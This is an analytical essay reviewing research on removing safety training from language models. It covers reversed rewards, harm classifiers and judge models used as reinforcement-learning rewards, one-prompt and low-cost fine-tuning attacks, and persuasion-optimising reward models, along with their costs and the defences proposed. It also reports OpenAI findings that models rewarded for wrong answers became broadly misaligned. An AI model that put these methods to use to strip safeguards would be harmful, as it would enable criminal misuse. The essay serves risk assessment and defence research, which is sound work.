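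Zhou and colleagues also tried the shortcut on four families of published models, mostly with 7 billion parameters. For comparison, they told the versions from before safety training to behave maliciously. Those versions gave harmful answers 15% to 27% of the time, on average across several sets of questions, and the shortcut raised this to between 27% and 58%. They describe the effect as a doubling, though for three of the four families the increase was between 64% and 76%. Strengthening the shortcut typically increased the harm at first and then reduced it, which they compared with over-optimisation.

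Harmful answers to ordinary questions also became more common, although in principle reversal should do most of its harm on dangerous questions and mainly make answers to ordinary ones less helpful. On one set of ordinary questions, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from about 5% to 24%. The researchers explain that their malicious instruction tended to make a reply begin badly, after which the models treated the conversation as harmful. The instruction and the reversal therefore both contributed to the 24% rate.

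These measurements are a poor guide to whether the harmful answers were any good, since an answer can score badly for being false or useless. The researchers' two automatic graders for the published models also disagreed. On one set of dangerous questions, the grader that saw only the answers flagged 36% of those from the Alpaca family, while the grader that also saw the questions flagged 68%. The experiment shows convincingly that preferences can push a model in either direction, but it didn't measure how much competent help a criminal would get.

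### A safety classifier as the reward

The strongest evidence about competent help comes from an experiment that used no reversed reward. In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning was a more dangerous way to remove safety training than the usual method, supervised training, in which a model learns to copy harmful answers written by others. Their reward favoured harmful answers and came from a small classifier that other researchers had already trained to detect such answers.

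That classifier comes from *Representation Noising* (2024), which presents a method for protecting models against harmful fine-tuning. The researchers needed to measure whether the method worked, but existing moderation tools were poor at judging an answer together with its question. So they trained a classifier on about 330,000 answers from BeaverTails, each labelled safe or unsafe. It scored 0.87 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A classifier like this gives harmful answers a high score, so developers can use it to filter them out, but Feng and colleagues used the score as a target to maximise.

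They gave both methods the same questions and hardware, and ran supervised training at three intensities. The reinforcement learning took 40 to 55 minutes per model. Of the supervised versions, the table shows the gentlest and the one that produced the most harmful answers. The first column of results gives the share of 313 dangerous requests that received a harmful answer. The second gives scores on a school mathematics test, and the third gives scores on a test of hazardous technical knowledge whose questions Feng and colleagues had rewritten to make a malicious purpose explicit.

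| Model | Training | Harmful answers | School maths | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | None | 9% | 81% | 16% |
| | Supervised, gentlest | 33% | 75% | 42% |
| | Supervised, most harmful | 65% | 36% | 42% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 73% | 79% | 50% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | None | 6% | 89% | 15% |
| | Supervised, gentlest | 30% | 88% | 30% |
| | Supervised, most harmful | 68% | 49% | 12% |
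| | Reinforcement learning | 79% | 89% | 65% |
| Ministral, 8 billion parameters | None | 20% | 73% | 15% |
| | Supervised, gentlest | 69% | 74% | 30% |
| | Supervised, most harmful | 71% | 43% | 25% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 84% | 75% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning produced the most harmful answers from every model and barely lowered their mathematics scores. With supervised training, more harmful models usually scored lower in mathematics. For the two Qwen models, the gentlest version preserved most of the mathematics score but left many refusals in place, and the most harmful version roughly halved the score. The trade-off was less strict than Feng and colleagues suggest, because Ministral's gentlest version was nearly as harmful as its most harmful one and lost no mathematical ability. Even with Ministral, reinforcement learning did better on hazardous knowledge.

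Reinforcement learning probably preserved more of the models' original ability because it picks among answers that the model wrote itself, and because a KL penalty kept the models near their starting points. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate someone else's answers, including their mistakes and style.

The models probably scored 15% or 16% on hazardous knowledge at first because they refused most of the questions. A classifier that only recognises harmful answers can't teach a model chemistry or computer security, so much of the later gain probably came from the models no longer refusing questions they could already answer. Whether the knowledge was new may not matter much to someone who wants to misuse a model.

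The measurement of harmful answers also favoured reinforcement learning somewhat. The team that built BeaverTails also built the grader, and BeaverTails labels had trained the classifier that supplied the reward, so the models had in effect been trained towards the grader's standard. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by testing on questions from other sources. They also used a much larger general-purpose model to judge the answers, and it rated the models from reinforcement learning as the most harmful in all six comparisons. The ranking is therefore probably right, but the exact gaps are less certain.

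Their main aim was to find a defence. Reinforcement learning needs a model to give varied answers to the same question, so that some earn more reward than others. The defence trains a model to answer harmful requests with hardly any variation, so there is little difference in reward to learn from. On average it reduced harmful answers after an attack by 52%, compared with 2.7% for the method from *Representation Noising*. A developer could therefore protect the language model and leave the classifier public. But this works only if developers protect models before release, and anyone can still download older, unprotected ones.

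### What the detectors had learned

A good detector of harm can be used to steer a system towards harm, whether its makers intended it as a penalty, a filter or a way to test a defence. The user chooses the direction afterwards, so what the detector has learned to recognise matters more than how many times the sign was reversed in a particular case.

OpenAI's reward model had learned which continuations people would not pick, and a rule in the instructions made one kind of bad text stand out. The losing answers in the comparisons Zhou's team used were a mixture of dangerous, rude and merely poor ones, so training against those preferences favours all three at once. The BeaverTails classifier had been trained to separate safe answers from a great many harmful ones labelled "unsafe", so its high scores were meant to be informative, whereas the low scores of an ordinary reward model are mostly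 a by-product. MegaSyn's predictor had learned from toxicity measurements, which are as meaningful for poisons as for safe compounds.

On this evidence, a classifier that detects harmful answers is more useful to an attacker than a reversed ordinary reward model, and it can be used as is. A rule that restricted reward models but not safety classifiers would leave out the tool that worked best in these experiments.

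None of the detectors measured whether a harmful plan would succeed. The classifier could detect that an answer described a fraud, but its labels didn't record whether the fraud would fool a bank. MegaSyn's predictor came closest because it estimated a physical effect, but it didn't cover how to make or use a weapon. The model or the person using it has to supply the missing competence. A detector trained on whether attacks had worked would be much more dangerous, because reinforcement learning could then make the attacks more effective, as well as making the model more willing to describe them.

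Training a model to do what a detector flags can also produce harmful behavior that the detector does not cover. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI rewarded reasoning models for giving incorrect answers in narrow subjects. The graders checked only whether answers were correct. As training continued, the models became more broadly misaligned, behaving badly in ways the graders had never rewarded. The effect was stronger in models without safety training. The researchers suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it that training can strengthen. Someone who trains a model with a detector for one small fault might therefore end up with a model that has many. But these models had learned to give incorrect answers, so they are poor assistants for crimes that require accurate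 information.

Rewarding wrong answers can also improve a model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics with rewards that had little connection to the correct answer, and with some that were negatively correlated with it. Certain models still became much better at mathematics. This could happen if the training mainly strengthened useful habits that the models already had, whatever the reward favoured. The result depended on the model, and it may not carry over from mathematics to criminal uses. Still, it means that a reversed reward does not reliably reverse a model's behaviour.

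## What preference data contain, and harmful uses that need no reversal

A preference label records which answer lost but not why. Suppose someone asks a model to write an appeal for a charity that doesn't exist. One answer is a convincing appeal, another is a claim not to know what a charity is, and a third breaks off into a string of symbols. A worker might reject the appeal because it is harmful, the claim of ignorance because it is unhelpful, and the symbols because they are badly written. The dataset would store all three rejections the same way.

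Training on swapped labels teaches a model to prefer the responses that were rejected. Whether the resulting model is dangerous, useless or garbled therefore largely depends on the mix of reasons for rejection in the dataset. Only a dangerous model supports the second premise, that the result does harm that matters.

### Why answers lose

In most preference data, harm explains only a small part of the labels. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compared preferred and rejected answers feature by feature. Toxic answers were somewhat more likely to be rejected, but the toxicity of preferred and rejected answers overlapped heavily. Refusing to answer made little difference, and length, sentiment and politeness each had a limited influence. Reversing labels like these would push a model slightly towards toxicity and several other faults.

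Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless comparisons, which Zhou and colleagues trained against, separate two of the reasons. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited this dataset, which developers had by then used to train more than 200 models. For the helpful part, workers asked a model for advice and chose the more helpful of two answers, considering quality, thoroughness and accuracy. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and then marked the more harmful of two, ignoring everything else.

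The helpful part makes up about 73% of the data, and much of it concerns everyday topics such as cooking, history and holidays. Swapping every label would mostly train a model to give worse advice on such topics.

Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred answers in the harmless part and found that few were refusals paired with a rejected answer that gave the requested help. One would expect that pattern, which is why the harmless part looks more dangerous to reverse. In 11.8% of the conversations, the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. In 44.5% it failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. In the remaining 43.7% the preferred answer was harmful and was preferred because the alternative was worse. The auditors classified the answers themselves, so another team might classify some differently, but clean refusals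 would probably still be a small minority.

This part of the data is better suited to reversal than it first appears, because when a worker preferred nonsense to a harmful answer, swapping the labels rewards an answer that was probably more coherent as well as more harmful. Reversing ordinary helpfulness data, by contrast, favours mistakes.

The pairs with two harmful answers are harder to interpret. Swapping their labels teaches a model to prefer the answer that workers judged more harmful, and Anthropic deliberately gave those workers no definition of harm. Their attempts to elicit harmful answers covered racist language, theft, drugs and violence, but also pranks and questions that could hardly lead to harm, such as whether time flows only forwards or what the model would write with alphabet soup. The labels don't record severity, so an offensive joke counts as much as a violent crime.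 A model trained on the reversed labels would therefore learn a good deal of rudeness along with any willingness to help criminals.

### Separate labels for harm and help

BeaverTails contains much more information about harm. It has 333,963 judgements of 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs, because about three workers judged each pair. The workers checked every pair against 14 categories of harm, including financial crime, drugs and weapons, self-harm and animal abuse, and counted it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. About 55% of the judgements were "unsafe".

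Two workers agreed about 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe. They agreed only 62% of the time on which of two answers was more helpful and 61% on which was more harmless, where guessing would produce about 50% agreement. Agreement on harmlessness was low even though Ji and colleagues required workers to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, which should have made agreement easier. The workers could usually tell whether an answer was harmful, but they were much less consistent about which of two harmful answers was worse.

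Because the workers ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, Ji and colleagues could train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then use both to train an assistant. Separate scores let a developer discourage dangerous answers without also discouraging thorough ones.

Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness are just as useful to someone who wants to train a harmful model. That person could reverse only the harmlessness score, or ignore it and directly reward helpful answers to criminal questions. Neither method requires reversing the helpfulness score, which would penalise accuracy and useful detail.

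*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a later dataset from the same group at Peking University, also grades each unsafe question-and-answer pair as minor, moderate or severe. It contains 265,000 pairs, which people and an AI system labelled together using 19 categories of harm. Minor harm is short-lived and affects individuals, moderate harm usually breaks the law, and severe harm is widespread and needs a national or international response.

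| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Labels for harm | Share labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless part of Anthropic's data | Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | Which of two answers is more harmful | No such label |
| BeaverTails | A model with 7 billion parameters | Safe or unsafe, and 14 categories | 55% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Safe or unsafe, 19 categories and three levels of severity | 46% |

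About 14% of the unsafe pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, or roughly 17,000, are graded as severe. Ji, Hong and colleagues used the severity grades to train a filter that assigned the right level 85% of the time, so that a company could treat a plan for mass harm differently from an insult. With the same grades, an attacker would not need to search for the worst material.

But the grades, like the BeaverTails labels, don't record whether the instructions would work. An answer about poisoning a reservoir could be graded as severe even if it named a harmless substance.

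Anthropic's separate collection of attempts to provoke harmful responses, from which BeaverTails took many of its questions, raises a similar problem. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) announced the release of 38,961 of these attempts. According to Anthropic's description of the files, each transcript includes the worker's rating of the attack's success and a reward model's harmlessness score. Those ratings help developers find weaknesses to fix, but they also point to the conversations in which a model behaved worst.

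### Willingness and ability

To give harmful help, a model needs both the willingness to attempt a harmful request and the ability to do it well. Safety training mostly reduces willingness. *Representation Noising*, the study whose classifier Feng and colleagues used as a reward, cites evidence that safety training leaves harmful capabilities in place and only stops the model from using them by default. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite research suggesting that preference training changes the style of a model's answers more than its knowledge.

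If preference training adds little knowledge in its normal direction, reversing it shouldn't add much either. The labels can hold little technical content. Each label records the answer to one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit of information. The labels for the 361,903 harmlessness comparisons in BeaverTails therefore carry at most about 45 kilobytes in total, the size of a plain text file of about 7,500 words.

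Disagreement among the workers lowers the figure further. If each worker is right with probability p and errs independently, two workers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement of 61% implies that p is about 73%. A label with that accuracy carries about a sixth of a bit, and the whole dataset therefore carries roughly 7 kilobytes.

That much data is plenty for training a model to answer instead of refusing, because this one habit applies to thousands of questions, but it is very little for teaching chemistry, especially since the workers did not choose answers based on the quality of the chemistry. Ji and colleagues required the workers to have a college education and good English, but no specialist training.

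The answers contain more information than the labels, but not much expertise. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 wrote the answers in BeaverTails, and they average 61 words in the smaller of the two published versions. An answer that short can show a model how to sound willing to help with a burglary, but it has little room for a plan.

Some models already comply with some harmful requests, so a reversed reward isn't needed to make them willing. *Representation Noising* reports dropping a planned test of its defence on malicious computer code because the models it started from didn't refuse to write it.

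Because the ability comes from the model, an old dataset can become more dangerous without anyone changing it. Training on the same 61-word answers that taught a weak model in 2023 to attempt a fraud could make a much stronger open-weight model attempt one competently. Removing refusals from a capable model can do serious harm.

Comparisons by specialists could change this. Suppose a model writes repair plans for a cracked bridge, and one plan in 20 is sound. If clarity is unrelated to soundness, an untrained judge who picks the clearest-looking of 12 plans will choose a sound one about 5% of the time. An engineer who can always recognise a sound plan will succeed whenever the 12 include at least one, which is about 46% of the time (1 − 0.95^12). A reward model that had learned the engineer's judgement could make the same choice without the engineer, and reinforcement learning with that reward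 model could increase the share of sound plans the model writes.

The engineer's comparisons still can't produce a plan the model would never have written. But for someone who needs a working plan, raising the success rate from 5% to 46% is in practice a gain in ability. A virologist's comparisons of laboratory protocols could have the same effect, and so could an experienced fraudster's comparisons of letters to a bank.

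The claim that preference data hold little expertise would therefore stop being true if the judges knew more than the model about how to make a harmful plan work and were asked to judge that. It would stop being true even sooner if the specialists also corrected the answers, because the dataset would then contain their knowledge in plain text. Expert judges alone do not make a dataset hazardous. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) analyses MultiPref, which already mixes expert and non-expert votes, but an expert's opinion about a polite, well-organised answer does not help someone build a weapon.

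Labels that come from a test don't require specialists. Running a program shows whether it crashes, and a person who has read an argument can report whether it changed their mind. Such labels can contain information about success that no judge had beforehand.

### Harmful answers as examples

Someone can also misuse a safety dataset without any reward, by ignoring the preference labels and training a model to imitate the harmful answers. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that safety datasets contain harmful answers on purpose, whereas scraped web text may contain toxic material by accident. The harmful answers are included because a model can't learn to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer unless the data contain both.

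Researchers who study defences routinely use BeaverTails in this way. *Representation Noising* describes imitating an attacker by training Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model on the dataset's harmful answers, and notes that other studies of attacks had used the dataset too. Training on 10,000 answers raised the model's average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74. When the paper's defence was applied first, the score rose only to 0.12 or 0.13.

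They also tried the ordinary remedy of giving the model more safety training before the attack, teaching it to refuse 10,000 unsafe BeaverTails questions. The attack was as effective as before. BeaverTails thus supplied data for the attack, for one of the attempted defences and, through the classifier, for the measure of harm. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still used BeaverTails answers to represent the attacker's data three years after the dataset's release.

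*Representation Noising* reports a control experiment that casts doubt on what the high scores mean. A network with random parameters, which had never learned any language, scored between 0.82 and 0.86 after training on the same 10,000 answers. That was higher than the Llama model's score after the same attack. The paper attributes this to the number of examples, which makes a model mimic the harmful text in the dataset.

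A network trained only on 10,000 short answers cannot plan a crime. Its score shows that the classifier responds to text that resembles BeaverTails, whether or not the model that produced it is competent. The Llama model was far more capable than the random network, but the scale couldn't show the difference. Studies that report only a harmfulness score therefore provide evidence about a model's willingness to give harmful answers but little about how useful those answers would be to a criminal.

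PKU-SafeRLHF contains about 122,000 answers labelled unsafe, which could serve the same purpose. Ji, Hong and colleagues also tried to make the answers clearer and report 32% less garbled or unclear text than in BeaverTails. Clearer answers are more useful to both safety researchers and attackers. Withholding the preference labels would prevent neither use, because imitation needs only the questions and answers.

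### Votes for the harmful answer

Some preference data favour harmful answers without any reversal, because the people who labelled the data preferred those answers. *EvalTree* (2025) examined votes from the Arena website on pairs of answers in which an automatic filter had flagged only one as toxic. The harmless answer was often a refusal. Visitors preferred the toxic answer in 51% of these pairs and the harmless one in 28%, and declared a tie in the remaining 21%.

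Other methods of analysis give similar results. *Feedback Forensics* found that general Arena votes do little to encourage less harmful answers or ethical considerations, unlike the other datasets in its comparison. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find what a dataset rewards without choosing in advance what to look for. They found that Arena visitors tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When they relabelled the harmful examples, models trained on the data became 37% safer by the paper's measure and lost no general performance.

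Ordinary chat logs have a related problem. Some developers use users' thanks or complaints as a cheap substitute for paid labels. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that, in two large collections of conversations, messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than others. When the researchers read these messages, they saw that many came from people who were trying to talk a model out of its safety training and praised it to encourage it to continue with a harmful task.

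Training on the toxic Arena pairs with their labels intact would teach a model to comply with toxic requests, and swapping the labels would make it more cautious. The harm is probably modest. Toxic text is more often offensive than dangerous, and the filter flagged only about 5% of the questions in the Arena data that *EvalTree* examined, though it misses many toxic ones. But a developer who screened releases by considering what a reversed reward would do could miss this risk.

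### Rewarding persuasion

A reward for political persuasion is a clearer example of one that can do harm without being reversed. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, reports three large experiments. British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. In total, 42,357 people took part 76,977 times. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The typical conversation lasted nine minutes.

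To build the reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's belief. They used it to select replies rather than for reinforcement learning. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is a mild form of optimisation, so there was little danger of the gibberish that comes from optimising a reward too strongly.

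With two open-weight Llama models, the method added 2.3 percentage points to an average effect of 7.3 points, an increase of almost a third. Training the same models to imitate more than 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.3 points, which could have been chance. The reward model had learned something that the conversations alone didn't convey, because its labels recorded how much each person's opinion had changed. In this respect it resembles MegaSyn's toxicity predictor more than a model trained on crowdworkers' votes. The participants needed no expertise in persuasion because they only had to report changes in their own opinions.

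The gain was smaller for models that companies had already trained thoroughly. It averaged 0.6 points across two experiments, on top of an effect of 9.8, and in one of them there was no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that those models gave more uniform replies, so the reward model had less variety to choose from. They also think their method understates what a reward could do, because it chose only among replies the language model had written under the same instructions.

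Hackenburg and colleagues report that the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for many people to run themselves, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Kobi Hackenburg said in the University of Oxford's announcement that very small, widely available models could be made as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. That is true of the model that wrote the replies, but a version of GPT-4o was choosing them. Nobody showed that a small reward model would choose as well, so the experiment did not produce a persuasive system that runs entirely on cheap hardware.

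The reward also made the models less accurate, even though it was not given for lying. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points, while the number of claims per conversation rose by about one. The false claims probably didn't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use invented information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers took part in the study, suggests that a model that makes more and more claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones.

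The scale of the possible harm is less certain. Two or three points on a 100-point scale could matter in a close election if a campaign reached millions of people, and the researchers warn that groups with little money could use such methods to promote extreme views. One month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. But these participants were paid and had agreed to discuss politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with a machine. The harm also depends on the cause being promoted, since a health service could use the same reward to encourage vaccination.

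A much simpler technique, instructing a model to focus on facts and evidence, added a similar 2.3 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive. The two gains come from different comparisons and could be combined, but someone who wanted a more persuasive model could get the second without collecting data or training anything.

The team published their analysis code and aggregated data but withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. They don't mention releasing the reward model in their data statement. They trained it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which keeps the parameters on the company's computers. An outsider who wanted to build a similar reward model would therefore have to pay thousands of people to argue with a chatbot and measure their opinions before and after. The unpublished conversations would save that person far more work than another set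 of votes on which chatbot people preferred.

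## How cheaply safety training is removed

The third premise depends on how much it costs to get a harmful model without a published reward model or preference dataset. In 2023, removing safety training from the most capable kind of open-weight model cost less than $200. It now costs a few dollars or nothing, and no longer requires collecting harmful answers.

### From $200 to a free download

When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, the 70-billion-parameter version was the most capable open-weight model, and Meta had invested heavily in its safety training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, reported undoing most of that training with a single GPU. Their budget of less than $200 covered renting the GPU and using a language model to write harmful questions and answers. They trained Llama 2 to imitate those answers,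 so they didn't need a reward, a judge model or published preference data.

The model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%) before the training and five afterwards. It also refused fewer requests to reproduce copyrighted material, which the training examples had not covered. Its scores on two standard tests, one of knowledge and one of common sense, each rose by about one percentage point, so it had lost no measurable ability.

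The team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and a person then read all of the altered model's answers to catch refusals the search missed.

Lermen and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, using a simple change to the prompt to trick the original models, but the models still refused 35% to 55% of the time. A trick also has to work again for each new request, whereas a model only has to be fine-tuned once.

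A year later, in *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, also removed the safety training from Meta's next generation of models. The 70-billion-parameter version took 45 minutes and less than $2.50 of computing time. The 8-billion-parameter version cost less than 50 cents, or nothing on an online service that lends out GPUs. Scores on exam-style tests barely changed.

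The two prices aren't directly comparable, because Volkov counted only the computing time and reused thousands of harmful questions and answers from Palisade's earlier projects. Someone starting from scratch would have to produce similar examples. Volkov also warns that a model can score well on the usual measure of success while writing gibberish.

Only one person has to remove the safety training from each model. Volkov points out that the changes fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of the model. A good altered version of the larger Llama 3 model was publicly available 20 days after Meta released the original. By 2026, Microsoft researchers who wanted altered models for comparison could download one for every model family in their study.

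The cheapest way to get a version of a popular model without its safety training is to download one that somebody else has made. The cost of removing the safety training oneself matters mainly for very new or obscure models, and for people who want a model to do something that the published versions do badly.

### One prompt and no harmful answers

Writing or generating thousands of harmful answers was the largest task left for attackers. Reinforcement learning removes it, because the model writes its own answers and the attacker only has to score them. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning outperformed supervised training, with scores from a classifier trained on BeaverTails. Two studies from 2026 show that a judge model can supply the scores instead, so withholding such classifiers and their training data may not stop these attacks.

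In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) removed the safety training of 15 models from six families, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using the same single prompt for each. The prompt was a fairly mild request that mentioned no violence or crime, and it came without an answer. A general-purpose language model scored each model's replies. Unlike a reversed helpfulness reward, this judge gave higher scores to more detailed answers as well as more compliant ones.

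Russinovich and colleagues tested the models on five collections of harmful requests and six tests of ordinary ability. They scored each model by multiplying the share of harmful requests it answered by the share of its ordinary ability it had kept, so a model that answered everything but had become incoherent would score close to zero. Training on the single prompt produced an average score of 79%, compared with 81% for training on a full set of prompts, and 69% and 58% for two older methods that edit a model's parameters directly.

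The results for one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters, are less uniform than the averages. On a collection of requests covering 44 kinds of harm, the share it answered rose from 13% to 93%. On three other collections the share rose from almost nothing to more than 90%, but on the fifth it reached only 46%. The model's math score rose from 79% to 82%, while its score for following precise instructions fell from 69% to 59%. The average change in ability was close to zero, but someone who wanted the model to carry out a long task might notice that it followed instructions less well.

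One prompt could have such a broad effect if many kinds of refusal depend on a shared measure of harm inside the model. To test this, the researchers asked one of Google's Gemma models to rate 100 requests from 0 (harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful), before and after the training. The average rating fell from 8.0 to 6.0, and the model rated 93 of the requests lower.

The same approach worked less well on an image generator. Training it on sexual prompts raised the share of harmful images for such prompts from 56% to nearly 90%, but had a weaker and less consistent effect on violent and disturbing images. Consistent with the earlier evidence on willingness and ability, Russinovich and colleagues suggest that refusal in a language model can be switched off to expose abilities the model already has, while the image generator may have lacked some of the concepts it needed.

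Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HarmRLVR*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same 64 harmful prompts. Supervised training also needed answers to the prompts, which the team obtained from a model without safety training. Reinforcement learning needed only the prompts and a judge model. They then tested five models on 820 harmful requests and counted an answer as compliant only if a different judge model gave it the highest of five harm ratings. They measured ordinary ability with a school mathematics test and two text-classification tests.

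| Model | Compliant before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Ordinary accuracy before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 2% | 84% | 97% | 78% | 66% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6% | 87% | 98% | 81% | 67% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 3% | 80% | 95% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version), 8 billion | 29% | 84% | 96% | 74% | 83% | 83% |
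| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 5% | 90% | 94% | 88% | 89% | 89% |

Average compliance rose from 9% to 96% with reinforcement learning and to 85% with supervised training. The DeepSeek model's compliance started higher than the others' because its developer had given it no dedicated safety training.

Liu and colleagues report that average accuracy rose from 82.0% to 83.3% after reinforcement learning, but the DeepSeek model accounts for that rise. Without it, the average falls from 83.9% to 83.4%, mostly because Llama 3.1 lost almost six points. These results are better evidence that most of the models kept their ability than that the attack improved them.

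Reinforcement learning also changed the models less than supervised training did. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the altered and original Llama 3 was 0.03 after reinforcement learning and 0.18 after supervised training. When the attack used ten prompts instead of 64, Llama 3 still complied with 89% of the harmful requests.

The Microsoft team used a commercial model as its judge, and the model's provider could in principle notice and block such use. Liu and colleagues used an open-weight judge, whose use nobody can block. Someone can therefore remove safety training with a prompt they write and a judge they download. A published reward model would help them only if it were better than that judge or cheaper to run.

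### Harmless training data

Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. Earlier researchers found that it sometimes made models more willing to answer harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of data and found a comparatively modest effect. Some of the supposedly harmless datasets also contained examples that moderation software flagged.

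The effect was much stronger when the training data consisted of harmless questions, reworded so that a model tended to refuse them, paired with their original, harmless answers. Training on these pairs taught the model to answer questions it had been refusing, and it also began to answer requests that really were harmful.

The spread depended on what else the model could learn from the examples. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues added the same alarming words to harmless questions in two ways, making two training sets. The model initially refused 94% of the first set and 91% of the second. It answered 5% of a separate collection of harmful requests after training on the first set, and 69% after training on the second. The researchers think the first set let the model learn a narrow rule for ignoring the alarming words, while the second forced it to refuse less in general. They ran each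 version only once, so small differences in their results mean little, but this difference is large.

A company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its products will probably do limited damage to the model's safety training, but it can't be sure without checking. In its own summary of the one-prompt study, Microsoft advises developers to test a model's safety as well as its abilities whenever they adapt it.

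Deliberate misuse is harder to detect. Wang and colleagues ran their questions and answers through an automatic filter and removed the roughly 9% it flagged. A company that screens customers' training data for harmful content might therefore find nothing wrong with the rest.

### Defences built into the model

Most existing defences against harmful fine-tuning target supervised training. Liu and colleagues tested two of them against reinforcement learning on Llama 3, and both helped only partly. The first, which strengthens a model before the attack, reduced compliance from 97% to 90%. The second, which repairs a model afterwards by moving its parameters back towards a safer region, lowered the average harm rating from 4.96 to 3.33 out of 5 at its stricter setting. A repair is useful to a company that has damaged a model by accident, but an attacker has no reason to apply it.

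Newer defences target attacks that use reinforcement learning. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) proposes reward neutralization, which trains a model to refuse in very short replies that contain almost no information. If every reply is equally useless to the attacker, they all earn the same reward, so the attacker's training can't steer the model towards harmful ones.

Cao attacked three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with and without this protection, and rated their answers for harm from 0 to 10. After 200 steps of training, the unprotected models' scores had risen from almost zero to between 7.3 and 9.0, while the protected models' scores stayed at 2.0 or below.

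The defence needed separate training for each of the two areas of harm tested, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, so a developer would have to anticipate every area that mattered. Cao tried only one kind of attack and did not test whether the protected models still performed well on ordinary tasks.

The sample answers are another reason to doubt the ratings. Late in the attack, an unprotected model answered a chemistry question with text about "highly unstable highly highly dangerous chemical structures", which reads like a result of over-optimisation and would not help anyone make anything. The protected model's reply was shorter but also nonsense.

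The defence that Feng and colleagues built, Token Buncher, also removes variation from a model's answers to harmful requests. They support it with a proof that

‖∇J‖ ≤ C √H,

where ‖∇J‖ is the strength of the push that a round of training can give to the model's parameters, H is the average uncertainty (entropy) of the model's answers, and C is a constant. If the uncertainty falls to zero, the push does too, whatever the reward. The square root makes this harder to achieve than it sounds, since a hundredfold cut in uncertainty lowers the limit only tenfold.

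A simple version of this defense, training models directly for low uncertainty, gave little protection. After an attack, two models trained this way still gave harmful answers to 37% and 41% of one set of requests, compared with about 45% for unprotected models. They had become predictable on the requests used in the defensive training but not on all new ones, and an attacker could use a reward to exploit the requests where their answers still varied.

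Feng and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning for the defensive training as well, which exposed the model to more of its own unusual answers. They also added random noise to the probabilities of words the model would hardly ever use in response to a harmful request. An attack has to move probability away from the refusal and towards other words, so it amplifies the noise and the model starts to write gibberish. After an attack, protected models scored lower on hazardous knowledge than unprotected models that nobody had attacked. The defence reduced performance on ordinary tasks by only 0.3%.

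Token Buncher is a defence against reinforcement learning, and Feng and colleagues combine it with other methods to deal with attackers who begin with supervised training. They also tested the defence against several attacks designed with knowledge of it, which is a better test than most defences receive. But a developer can't update the protection in weights it has already published, so attackers can spend months trying new methods on them and need to succeed only once before sharing the result.

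### Defences run by a service

Some companies offer reinforcement learning as a service. The customer supplies the questions and a program that scores the answers, and the company trains and hosts the model. In November 2026, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues showed in *Bait* that a customer could use one such service to remove a model's safety training for as little as $20. On one standard set of harmful requests, the harm score of the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS rose from 0.25% to 79%. They used questions from BeaverTails and a reward model that favoured harmful answers, so the $20 indicates the cost of computing, but not the full cost to someone without published material to use.

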